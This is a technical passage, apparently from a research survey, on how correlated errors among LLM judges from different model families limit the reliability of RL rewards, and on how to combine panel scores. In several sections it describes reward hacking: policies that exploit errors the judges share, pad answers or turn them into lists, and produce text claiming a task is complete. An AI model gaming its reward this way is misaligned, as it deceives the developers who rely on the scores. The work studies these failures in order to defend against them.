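With the correlations from Scarinci and colleagues, three judges from one family are equivalent to $3/(1+2\times0.53)$, or about 1.5, independent judges, and three from different families to about 1.8. Adding more judges raises these figures to at most 1.9 and 2.9. The table repeats the calculation for the other measurements. For RewardBench, the two correlations follow from the overall mean of 0.440 and the gap of 0.109 between same-family and cross-family pairs.

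| Measurement | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Three judges, one family | Three judges, three families | Ceiling, one family | Ceiling, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues, product claims | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 1.79 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.54 | 0.43 | 1.44 | 1.61 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
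| Liu, solving problems | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Replacing three judges from one family with three from different families thus adds between 0.1 and 0.3 of an effective judge, a small gain for a panel with three times as many families. In the product study, three families with one prompt each labelled 91.8% of products correctly, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts and 88.0% for a single configuration.

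These figures may not carry over to a reward, because they all come from tasks with a fixed set of items and either a small set of permitted labels or a definite answer. A policy's answers change during training, so the judges' errors on them may be more or less correlated than in these studies. The studies also measured correlation across different items, so their figures can include shared errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally, which do no harm in GRPO.

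The formula also treats the judges as equally accurate. When they aren't, a panel can be less accurate than its best judge. On RewardBench, the best of Kohli's judges was right 95.5% of the time, and the panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time.

### Why do different families make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes in a much larger set of models. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with a third by chance. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

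On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Someone who picks the strongest judge from each of three families may therefore lose some of the independence that the different families were meant to provide.

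Models from different families can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes matter for judging because a judge without an answer key tends to accept errors it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from that model's family.

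The trend may be toward more overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often just by being right:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 0.6 to the right answer on four-option questions. Unrelated models would agree about 41% of the time. If these two agree 65% of the time, their similarity is $(0.65-0.41)/(1-0.41)$, or about 0.4.

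By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, and this held for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). A judge from another family may still favour a policy if the two make similar mistakes.

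Goel and colleagues also found that strong models trained on labels from weaker ones gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The training was supervised, not RL, but the result suggests that a model from a different family can contribute knowledge as well as cancel errors.

Nobody has separated the causes of this similarity, but one is that developers pretrain on much of the same public web text, so their models pick up the same conventions and misconceptions. Liu looked at science questions on which every model in a panel gave the same wrong answer and found shared habits, such as reporting a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit. Post-training probably adds to the overlap, because developers reward answers that fit similar ideas of what is helpful and well organised. Asking judges to reason first doesn't necessarily make them more independent. When Kohli's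 judges did so on the sentence pairs, their mean correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

### Distillation between families

Distillation links families more directly, by training one family's models on another's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for training smaller Qwen models. In another, a university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to further train Qwen2.5 72B. A panel with a GPT judge and a Qwen judge may therefore include one model that was trained on the other's outputs.

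In September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' AI development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted. A developer could use such a list to avoid putting a model and one distilled from it on the same judge panel.

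Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

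This reporting does not measure the effect on judges. The leakage experiments by Li and colleagues make an effect plausible, since judges favoured models that had learned, even indirectly, from the judges' outputs. But distillation by Chinese companies cannot fully explain correlated errors, because two of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel contained only American models.

### What averaging removes

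The effective number of judges describes how much error remains after averaging, but not what kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put all the judges' scores on a common scale and split each score into three parts:

$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

The first part, $q$, is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The prompt offset, $b_j$, is how much judge $j$ overrates or underrates every answer to that prompt. The error, $e_j$, varies from one answer to another. The prompt offset cancels in GRPO, so only the error can push the policy in the wrong direction.

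Now write the error as $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common-mode error, the part that all the judges share, and $u_j$ belongs to judge $j$ alone. If these parts are independent and the judges' own errors have equal variance, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging divides the judge-specific variance by the number of judges but does not reduce the common-mode variance. In this model, the correlation $\rho$ is the common-mode share of each judge's error variance. At the cross-family correlation of 0.34, a judge with an error variance of 1 has a common-mode variance of 0.34 and a judge-specific variance of 0.66. Averaging three judges reduces the judge-specific part to 0.22, for a total of 0.56. Averaging thirty would reduce it to 0.02, for a total of 0.36, and the total cannot fall below 0.34 however many judges are added.

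When every judge on the panel prefers the same style of answer, that preference is a common-mode error, meaning one that all the judges share. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, which is why it made no difference in the earlier example of three judges.

Afrin and Shihab also measured real errors, using trained reward models instead of prompted judges. Four models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Two DeBERTa models were equivalent to about 1.1. The experiment cannot show whether mixing families helped, because they tested no pair of models from different families. They also treated the scores of another reward model, built on Llama, as the true quality, which probably made the errors look more alike than they were.

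### Why agreement does not certify a reward

It is tempting to trust a reward more when the judges agree. Disagreement on an answer is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, $\bar r$:

$$D=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

Common-mode error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it disappears from $D$. If the judges have the same prompt offsets, the expected disagreement is

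$$\mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

which contains no trace of $c$. Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging reduces and misses the error that averaging leaves behind.

Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.5 and three judges all give it 0.8, while a better answer deserves 0.7 and receives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The panel's average is 0.3 too high for the first answer and exactly right for the second. Training on these averages would favour the worse answer, and discarding answers with high disagreement would remove the better one.

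A panel whose judges disagree more can have less error in its average score. Suppose two panels each have three judges, and each judge has an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the judges' errors correlate at 0.9, so expected disagreement is 0.07 and the variance of the average error is 0.93. In the second, they correlate at 0.1, so expected disagreement is 0.60 and the variance of the average error is 0.40.

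How reliable a unanimous verdict is depends on the task. An expert who checked 100 of the product labels on which all 21 configurations agreed found nothing to correct. Kohli's nine judges, however, were wrong on 9.1% of the sentence pairs on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In Liu's experiments, unanimous panels were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Shared errors are not always rarer in mathematics, though. All the models gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench, slightly more than the 3.0% on GPQA.

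More careful analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Choose any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the answers to each prompt. Then imagine a second world with different qualities and different errors:

$$q'(x,y)=q(x,y)+h(x,y),\qquad e'_j(x,y)=e_j(x,y)-h(x,y)$$

In that world each judge's score is

$$q'+b_j+e'_j=q+h+b_j+e_j-h=r_j$$

The scores are identical in both worlds, so every statistic computed from them, including disagreement between judges, is also identical. But the common-mode error differs by $h$, so no analysis of the scores alone can determine its size.

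For instance, suppose $h$ is larger for longer answers. Longer answers may be better, in which case the judges are right to prefer them, or length may add nothing and all the judges overrate it. To tell which is true, we need an anchor, such as an answer key or human ratings, or an assumption about the form that shared errors take. This problem arose in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where judges from three families agreed that training had improved the policy until the researchers took the rubric away.

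### When the anchor is wrong

An anchor has errors of its own, and these can make judges look more correlated than they are. Suppose the anchor gives $q+\eta$ instead of $q$, where the noise $\eta$ is independent of the judges' errors and has variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting the anchor from each judge's score puts the same $-\eta$ into every estimated error. That adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and every covariance, so the measured correlation becomes

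$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

If the noise in the reference labels has a quarter of the variance of a judge's errors, a true correlation of 0.34 between two judges' errors will be measured as 0.47. This increase is about as large as the gap between the lowest and highest cross-family figures in the table above, so noise in the reference labels could explain some of the variation between studies.

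Even answer keys can contribute to this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did so on six others. In some cases, the paper found, the models agreed because the test was flawed. Subjective ratings may have a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, errors relative to human labels correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. That correlation probably reflects both shared model error and the labellers' own taste.

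Measuring each judge's error against a different anchor would fix the problem if the anchors' errors were independent, because their noise would cancel. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation with a true variance of 0.625. Estimates reached as high as 1.63 with a single noisy anchor but stayed at 0.62 with two. However, independent anchors are hard to find for open-ended tasks. When two reward models from different families ranked answers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have ranked the open-ended answers poorly.

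### How much error can a search find?

A panel's average error may be harmless on typical answers and still do damage when a system searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab analysed a simple search in which a model writes $K$ answers and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. That choice favours answers the panel overrates. Leaving aside the prompt offset, the expected gap between the chosen answer's score and its true quality is at most

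$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $v$ limits the spread of the panel's average error and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the variance.

The proof starts from the largest error among the candidates, since the chosen answer cannot have a larger one. Let $z_k$ be the panel's average error on candidate $k$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb E\max_k z_k\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda z_k}\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

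The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives the bound.

The next table applies it to 16 answers and judges with an error variance of 1, using the correlations from Scarinci and colleagues. The bounds are in standard deviations of one judge's error.

| Panel | $v$ | Bound for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Three judges, one family | 0.69 | 1.95 |
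| Three judges, three families | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Unlimited judges, one family | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| Unlimited judges, different families | 0.34 | 1.37 |

Three judges from different families do almost as well as any number from one family. This is the calculation's best argument for mixing families, but it rests on the study with the widest gap between within-family and cross-family correlations.

Because $v$ equals $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, a panel scoring $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ answers has the same bound as one judge scoring $K$. The bound is 2.35 for one judge and 16 answers. Three judges from one family reach that bound at about 57 answers, and three from different families reach it at about 141. Searching over more answers still raises the bound, but slowly.

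These numbers are better for comparing panels than for predicting errors, because the bounds are loose. In 120 simulated settings, the average gap between the chosen answer's score and its quality was at most 56% of the bound. A separate bound on lost quality (how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one available) is twice as large, and the simulated losses were at most 12% of it.

With real reward models, averaging reduced score inflation more than it improved the choice of answer. When Afrin and Shihab searched 32 answers, using the panel of four models instead of one cut the inflation from 1.19 to 0.80 for answers from one small model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. In a separate test on school mathematics, checked against an answer key, averaging five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage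 points more often than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this result is weak evidence about stronger policies.

### Why continued training can break the bound

Besides a measured correlation, the bound requires that errors average zero over the candidate answers and that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. A panel can violate both conditions and still do well on an ordinary test. It might score nearly every answer accurately but badly overrate one rare kind, such as text stating that the task is already complete. Such answers would barely affect the measured variance, but a search for high-scoring answers might find them.

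The candidates must also come from the distribution for which those assumptions hold. They needn't be independent of one another, and the search may use earlier scores to choose the next candidate. But given the earlier candidates and their scores, the errors on the next candidate must still average zero and stay within the same limit.

RL can break this condition because each update also reinforces answers that scored well by mistake, which can raise the average error on the policy's new answers above zero. The rising exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues fits this pattern. Setting $K$ to the total number of answers in a run does not make the bound hold, because the later answers come from a different distribution. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover a policy that keeps training against its judges.

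Training against a panel may also change how correlated the judges' errors are. An error that only one of three judges makes adds a third of its size to the average score, while an error that all three make adds its full size. Answers that trigger shared errors therefore get more reward, and the policy may produce more of them as training continues. A panel equivalent to 1.8 independent judges before training could be equivalent to fewer by the end. None of these studies tracked that number through a training run, and detecting the change would require an anchor in addition to the panel's own scores.

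## How should judges be chosen and their scores combined?

A developer with several judges has to combine their scores into one reward per answer, usually by averaging them. But an average gives the judges equal influence only if they use the scoring scale in similar ways, and they often don't.

### Putting judges on one scale

Suppose judge A scores answer P at 0.20 and answer Q at 0.80, while judges B and C each score P at 0.72 and Q at 0.68. Two of the three judges score P higher, but Q has the higher average (0.72 versus 0.55) because judge A's scores are much further apart than the other judges' scores.

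If A's scores usually have a standard deviation of 0.30, and those of B and C have one of 0.02, then all three preferences are equally strong by each judge's own standards. The usual correction is

$$r_j=\frac{s_j-\mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

where $s_j$ is judge $j$'s raw score, and $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a calibration set. P now leads by 2 with B and C and trails by 2 with A, so the average favours P by about 0.67.

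Subtracting $\mu_j$ makes no difference to a plain mean in GRPO, because constant offsets cancel. It matters for a median or a minimum, which compare one judge's score with another's. Without it, a harsh judge would supply the minimum for nearly every answer, and the other judges would rarely affect the reward.

Afrin and Shihab estimate the two constants on data they use for nothing else. If they instead standardized each judge's scores within each GRPO group, they would magnify differences of 0.01 that may be noise. GRPO's own division by the standard deviation can do the same.

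Other methods fit judges to human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) has each new judge score the same 32 conversations, then shifts and rescales its scores to match a target mean and standard deviation. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats scores as a ranking, where a 4 is better than a 3 but not by a fixed amount, and matches them to human ratings by percentile. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from judge scores to human scores. The curve usually has flat steps, so answers that the judge scored differently can end up tied, which gives GRPO less to learn from.

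To test the effect of bad scaling, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) distorted judges' scales in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, for example by making some judges too generous. A plain mean of the scores then explained up to 40% less of the variation in preferences, while combinations fitted to the preference data stayed fairly stable.

Calibration can also go out of date during training. If a policy learns to push one judge's scores toward the top of the scale, their spread will shrink. Recomputing $\tau_j$ would then magnify the few remaining differences and give more influence to the judge that the policy has already exploited.

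### Five rules for combining scores

Once the scores are comparable, a developer can combine them in several ways:

- The mean adds the scores and divides by the number of judges.
- The median takes the middle score.
- The minimum takes the lowest score.
- A disagreement penalty subtracts some multiple of the scores' standard deviation or variance from their mean.
- Covariance weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors are large or overlap with other judges' errors. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the errors, the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

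Suppose three judges, whose scores are already on the same scale, give answer X scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and answer Y scores of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65. For covariance weighting, suppose also that all three judges' errors have equal variance, the first two judges' errors correlate at 0.8, and the third judge's errors are independent of theirs. The weights are then 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
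|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.67 | X |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.65 | X |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.65 | Y |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.64 | Y |
| Covariance weighting | 0.62 | 0.66 | Y |

The size of the penalty can also change the choice. Subtracting half the variance puts Y narrowly ahead, 0.666 to 0.660, while subtracting a tenth of it leaves X ahead. Covariance weighting chooses Y because it treats two judges with similar errors as little more evidence than one. It is the only one of these rules that accounts for how closely related the judges are, but it needs an anchor to estimate their errors.

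The right choice depends on why the third judge disagrees about X. It may have detected a serious mistake that the others missed, or it may have misread the answer. The next table shows how each rule responds when three judges' scores start equal and some of the scores then change by one point.

| Rule | One judge overrates the answer | Two judges overrate it | All three overrate it | One judge alone notices a fault |
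|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.33 | +0.67 | +1 | −0.33 |
| Median | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.14 | +0.20 | +1 | −0.80 |

Averaging three judges' scores gives a policy a third of a point of reward for each point it adds to one judge's score by fooling it. With the median, the policy has to fool two judges, and with the minimum, all three. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the reward when the policy fools only one judge. None of these rules helps when all three judges make the same mistake (common-mode error).

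Taking the median protects against one unreliable judge by ignoring it, but it also ignores a judge that is the only one to be right. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three judges could either pick a side or declare the evidence conflicting. In almost half of the cases where the majority wrongly picked a side, one judge had correctly voted "conflicting". Compared with majority vote, letting any one judge block a decision raised the share of conflicting cases recognised from 77.3% to 89.3%, but lowered accuracy on cases with a clear side from 78.0% to 67.0%.

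As with that veto, one mistaken judge can give a good answer a low reward if the minimum score is used. The minimum is also noisier than the mean or median. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the variance of the combined error is 0.33 for the mean, 0.45 for the median and 0.56 for the minimum. Using the minimum therefore protects against a fooled judge but makes the reward less precise on ordinary answers.

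Evaluators have begun to examine these choices. *RoPoLL* (2026) notes that the original proposal for cross-family panels used the mean without justifying it. It recommends the geometric median, which extends the median to judges that score several qualities at once and tolerates arbitrary scores from any minority of the judges. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores. If one judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and takes the mean of the other two. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, using the mean instead of the median would have changed the combined score by over 0.05 in more than half of the sets on the two dimensions requiring the most professional judgment.

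*DLawBench* prefers the median partly because scores of 1, 1 and 0 then give 1, rather than an in-between value that no judge gave. In RL, in-between values are useful because they lead to fewer ties within a GRPO group. With three pass-or-fail judges, the mean has four possible values, while the median has two.

### Lessons from ensembles of trained reward models

Researchers tested several of these rules on trained reward models before trying them on prompted judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. All five started from the same pretrained Pythia model and differed only in their random seed. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate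 disagreement between human annotators.

The researchers used these ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With correct labels, combining scores by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but quality eventually started to fall with the mean, though not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

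They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL method from which GRPO derives. The minimum and the penalty reduced reward hacking, but stopped it only after the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent hacking, which noticeably lowered quality. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members.

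That experiment suited conservative rules. Its small reward models learned from partly random labels, so many of their errors were probably not shared, and disagreement can reveal such errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences instead and compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. To build them, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model.

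Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than those that shared it. At the largest size, two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 in 40% of cases, compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining. When reward models of this size chose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 90.0% of the time if the scores were averaged across models with different pretraining. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single model. Taking the mean score was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it. Taking the minimum was generally worse, although conservative rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest summarization reward models, whose scores may have been noisier.

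In RL, the advantage of different pretraining depended heavily on the reward model's size. The table shows the reward a larger evaluator assigned to dialogue policies trained with a weak KL penalty.

| Source of the reward | 220-million-parameter reward models | 3-billion-parameter reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.35 | 2.32 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 1.22 | 2.55 |

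The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 model, not trained on that data, also preferred the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking than the evaluator did.

Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after RL against the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

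These results support choosing judges that already differ before they are fine-tuned, but the five T5 models had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same corpus. Models from different families differ in more ways, so they might disagree more usefully. But all the reward models learned from the same preference data, which might explain why they all rewarded lists, and mixing base models would not remove that cause.

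Much of the later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need by making their members more alike. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in a final layer or in small added sets of parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews these methods along with weight averaging, which merges several reward models into one. All of these methods save memory but lose the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. Weight averaging is also impossible across families with different architectures.

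*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged rewards from evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, but training still ended in reward hacking.

A panel can also be used to produce the training data for one reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the combined verdicts of the prompted judges that helped annotate its data. The reward model averaged 88.6 across the benchmarks and the judges averaged 86.0, although the judges did better on two benchmarks that emphasize correctness. A trained model can therefore replace an expensive panel during RL, but the policy is then trained against a single fixed scorer again.

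### Do elaborate rules beat the mean?

Afrin and Shihab also used their school mathematics test to compare combination rules. They tried all 31 panels that can be formed from the test's five reward models (three DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral), including single models. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each panel picked one. They tuned the rules on problems separate from the 120 in the final test.

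Averaging all five models' scores increased correct choices by 2.8 points over single models. It also reduced score inflation (the chosen answer's score minus its quality) by 0.107 on the study's standardized scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139).

The more elaborate rules barely improved on the mean. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32 answers. The mean picked a correct answer on 12 problems, and the minimum, the disagreement penalty and covariance weighting each picked one on 13, a difference well within chance. The best single model picked one on 9. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that did not inflate scores more than the mean did.

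This is weak evidence for preferring the mean in general. The audit used one type of problem and one very weak model to write the answers. It also didn't train a policy, so it couldn't test the main argument for a minimum or a penalty, that during long training a policy will learn to exploit whichever judge is easiest to fool.

Sprejer and colleagues got a better result with a learned combination. Their ten judges each scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and a small neural network learned to predict an overall preference from the ten scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in preferences, compared with 49.8% for the mean score and 35.3% for the best single judge. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so the result may not hold for real people's preferences.

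More than half of the network's improvement over the mean also seems to have come from better scaling. Fitting a straight line to the simpler scores raised the figure to 54.4%. Stretching or shifting the final reward like this would not change GRPO's advantages. Unequal weights probably help more when judges measure different qualities than when they all give an overall score.

Any learned rule for combining scores also needs labelled answers. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that a larger panel can add information but also uses up labels that the developer needs to calibrate the panel and check that it works. When labels are scarce, averaging the judges' standardized scores is a sensible default. Some training methods instead weight judges by confidence or drop disputed answers.

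### Accuracy or variety?

A developer choosing a second judge may have to decide between an accurate relative of the first judge and a weaker model from another family. Let the first judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the second's a standard deviation of $k$, with correlation $\rho$. Averaging the two reduces the error variance only if

$$\frac{1+k^2+2\rho k}{4}<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho$$

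Scarinci and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. At 0.34, the plain mean of two judges is better than the first judge alone only if the second judge's errors are less than about 1.43 times as large as the first's. At 0.53, the limit is about 1.28, so choosing judges from different families allows the second judge to be only slightly weaker.

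### Can the judge tell one policy's answers apart?

Judges also need to distinguish between answers from the same policy, and these answers may be quite similar. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures this with the tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%.

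In one study, researchers trained two small Qwen policies on medical and science questions. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings led to higher test scores than verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often. On one science test, for example, the score was 0.589 with ratings and 0.557 with verdicts.

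Most of the other gains were smaller, and with a weaker Qwen judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. Finer scores seem to help when the judge is good enough for the extra detail to be meaningful, but they don't guarantee fewer ties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted judges tend to give several candidate answers the same rating even on a scale from 1 to 10.

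A panel can break some ties, because one judge may score two answers differently when another scores them equally. A judge that gives every answer the same score does little harm if the panel's scores are averaged, but if the lowest score is used, a constant low score would erase the whole training signal. *VoirDire* (2026) removes judges that give constant scores before it combines the rest, and for free-form scores it keeps only judges that return a valid number on more than 70% of items.

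### Does the judge need to match the policy?

One result seems to be evidence against cross-family judges. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, against 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward model's starting point | Reward model's preference data | Number of reward models | Their benchmark scores | Policy's score after PPO |
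|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The other three reward models were deliberately poor. The Llama-based models had the best benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 finished answers, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

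The mismatched models in this experiment, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens), because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement, so the experiment included no Qwen or Gemma reward model. If such a small difference in origin can matter this much, a larger one might be worse, but the experiment did not test this.

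It also included no prompted judges. A prompted judge reads the answer as ordinary text, so its tokenizer doesn't need to match the policy's. Gunjal and colleagues successfully trained policies with prompted judges from other families, and so did Bhattarai and colleagues. The warning therefore applies mainly to trained reward models. A developer who follows the warning should also expect some family bias, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers by the model they started from.

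### Cost and access

Adding judges increases the number of calls, but the way judges apply a rubric can affect that number more. Some developers call the judge separately for each criterion, while others ask for all the verdicts in one call. With ten criteria, three judges that assess them together make three calls per answer, fewer than the ten made by one judge that assesses them separately. However, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* warns that the choice between assessing criteria together or separately also affects the quality of the judgments and the trained policy.

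The judges can work in parallel, but each training step has to wait for the slowest one. A failed call can also distort an answer's average score. Suppose a lenient judge gives every answer 0.9 and two others give 0.5, for an average of 0.63. If the lenient judge fails to score one answer, that answer's average drops to 0.50 and GRPO will push the policy away from it, although no judge rated it lower. Dropping that judge's scores for the whole group is safer. Subtracting each judge's usual score before averaging also helps.

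Developers don't have to run every judge at every step. *LASeR* (2024) uses a bandit algorithm to pick one trained reward model per training step. The algorithm tries the available models and increasingly favours those that have worked well. *LASeR* reports better results than ensembles. The same approach could choose among prompted judges from different families, as long as one judge scores all the answers in a group.

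Some methods need a judge's token probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, for example, uses the log-probability that each evaluator assigns to the word "Yes", which gives a fine-grained score and few ties. Developers can read these values from open-weight models that they run themselves. If a provider's interface returns only text, developers have to use that judge's written scores, or ask it several times and average the results, which costs more.

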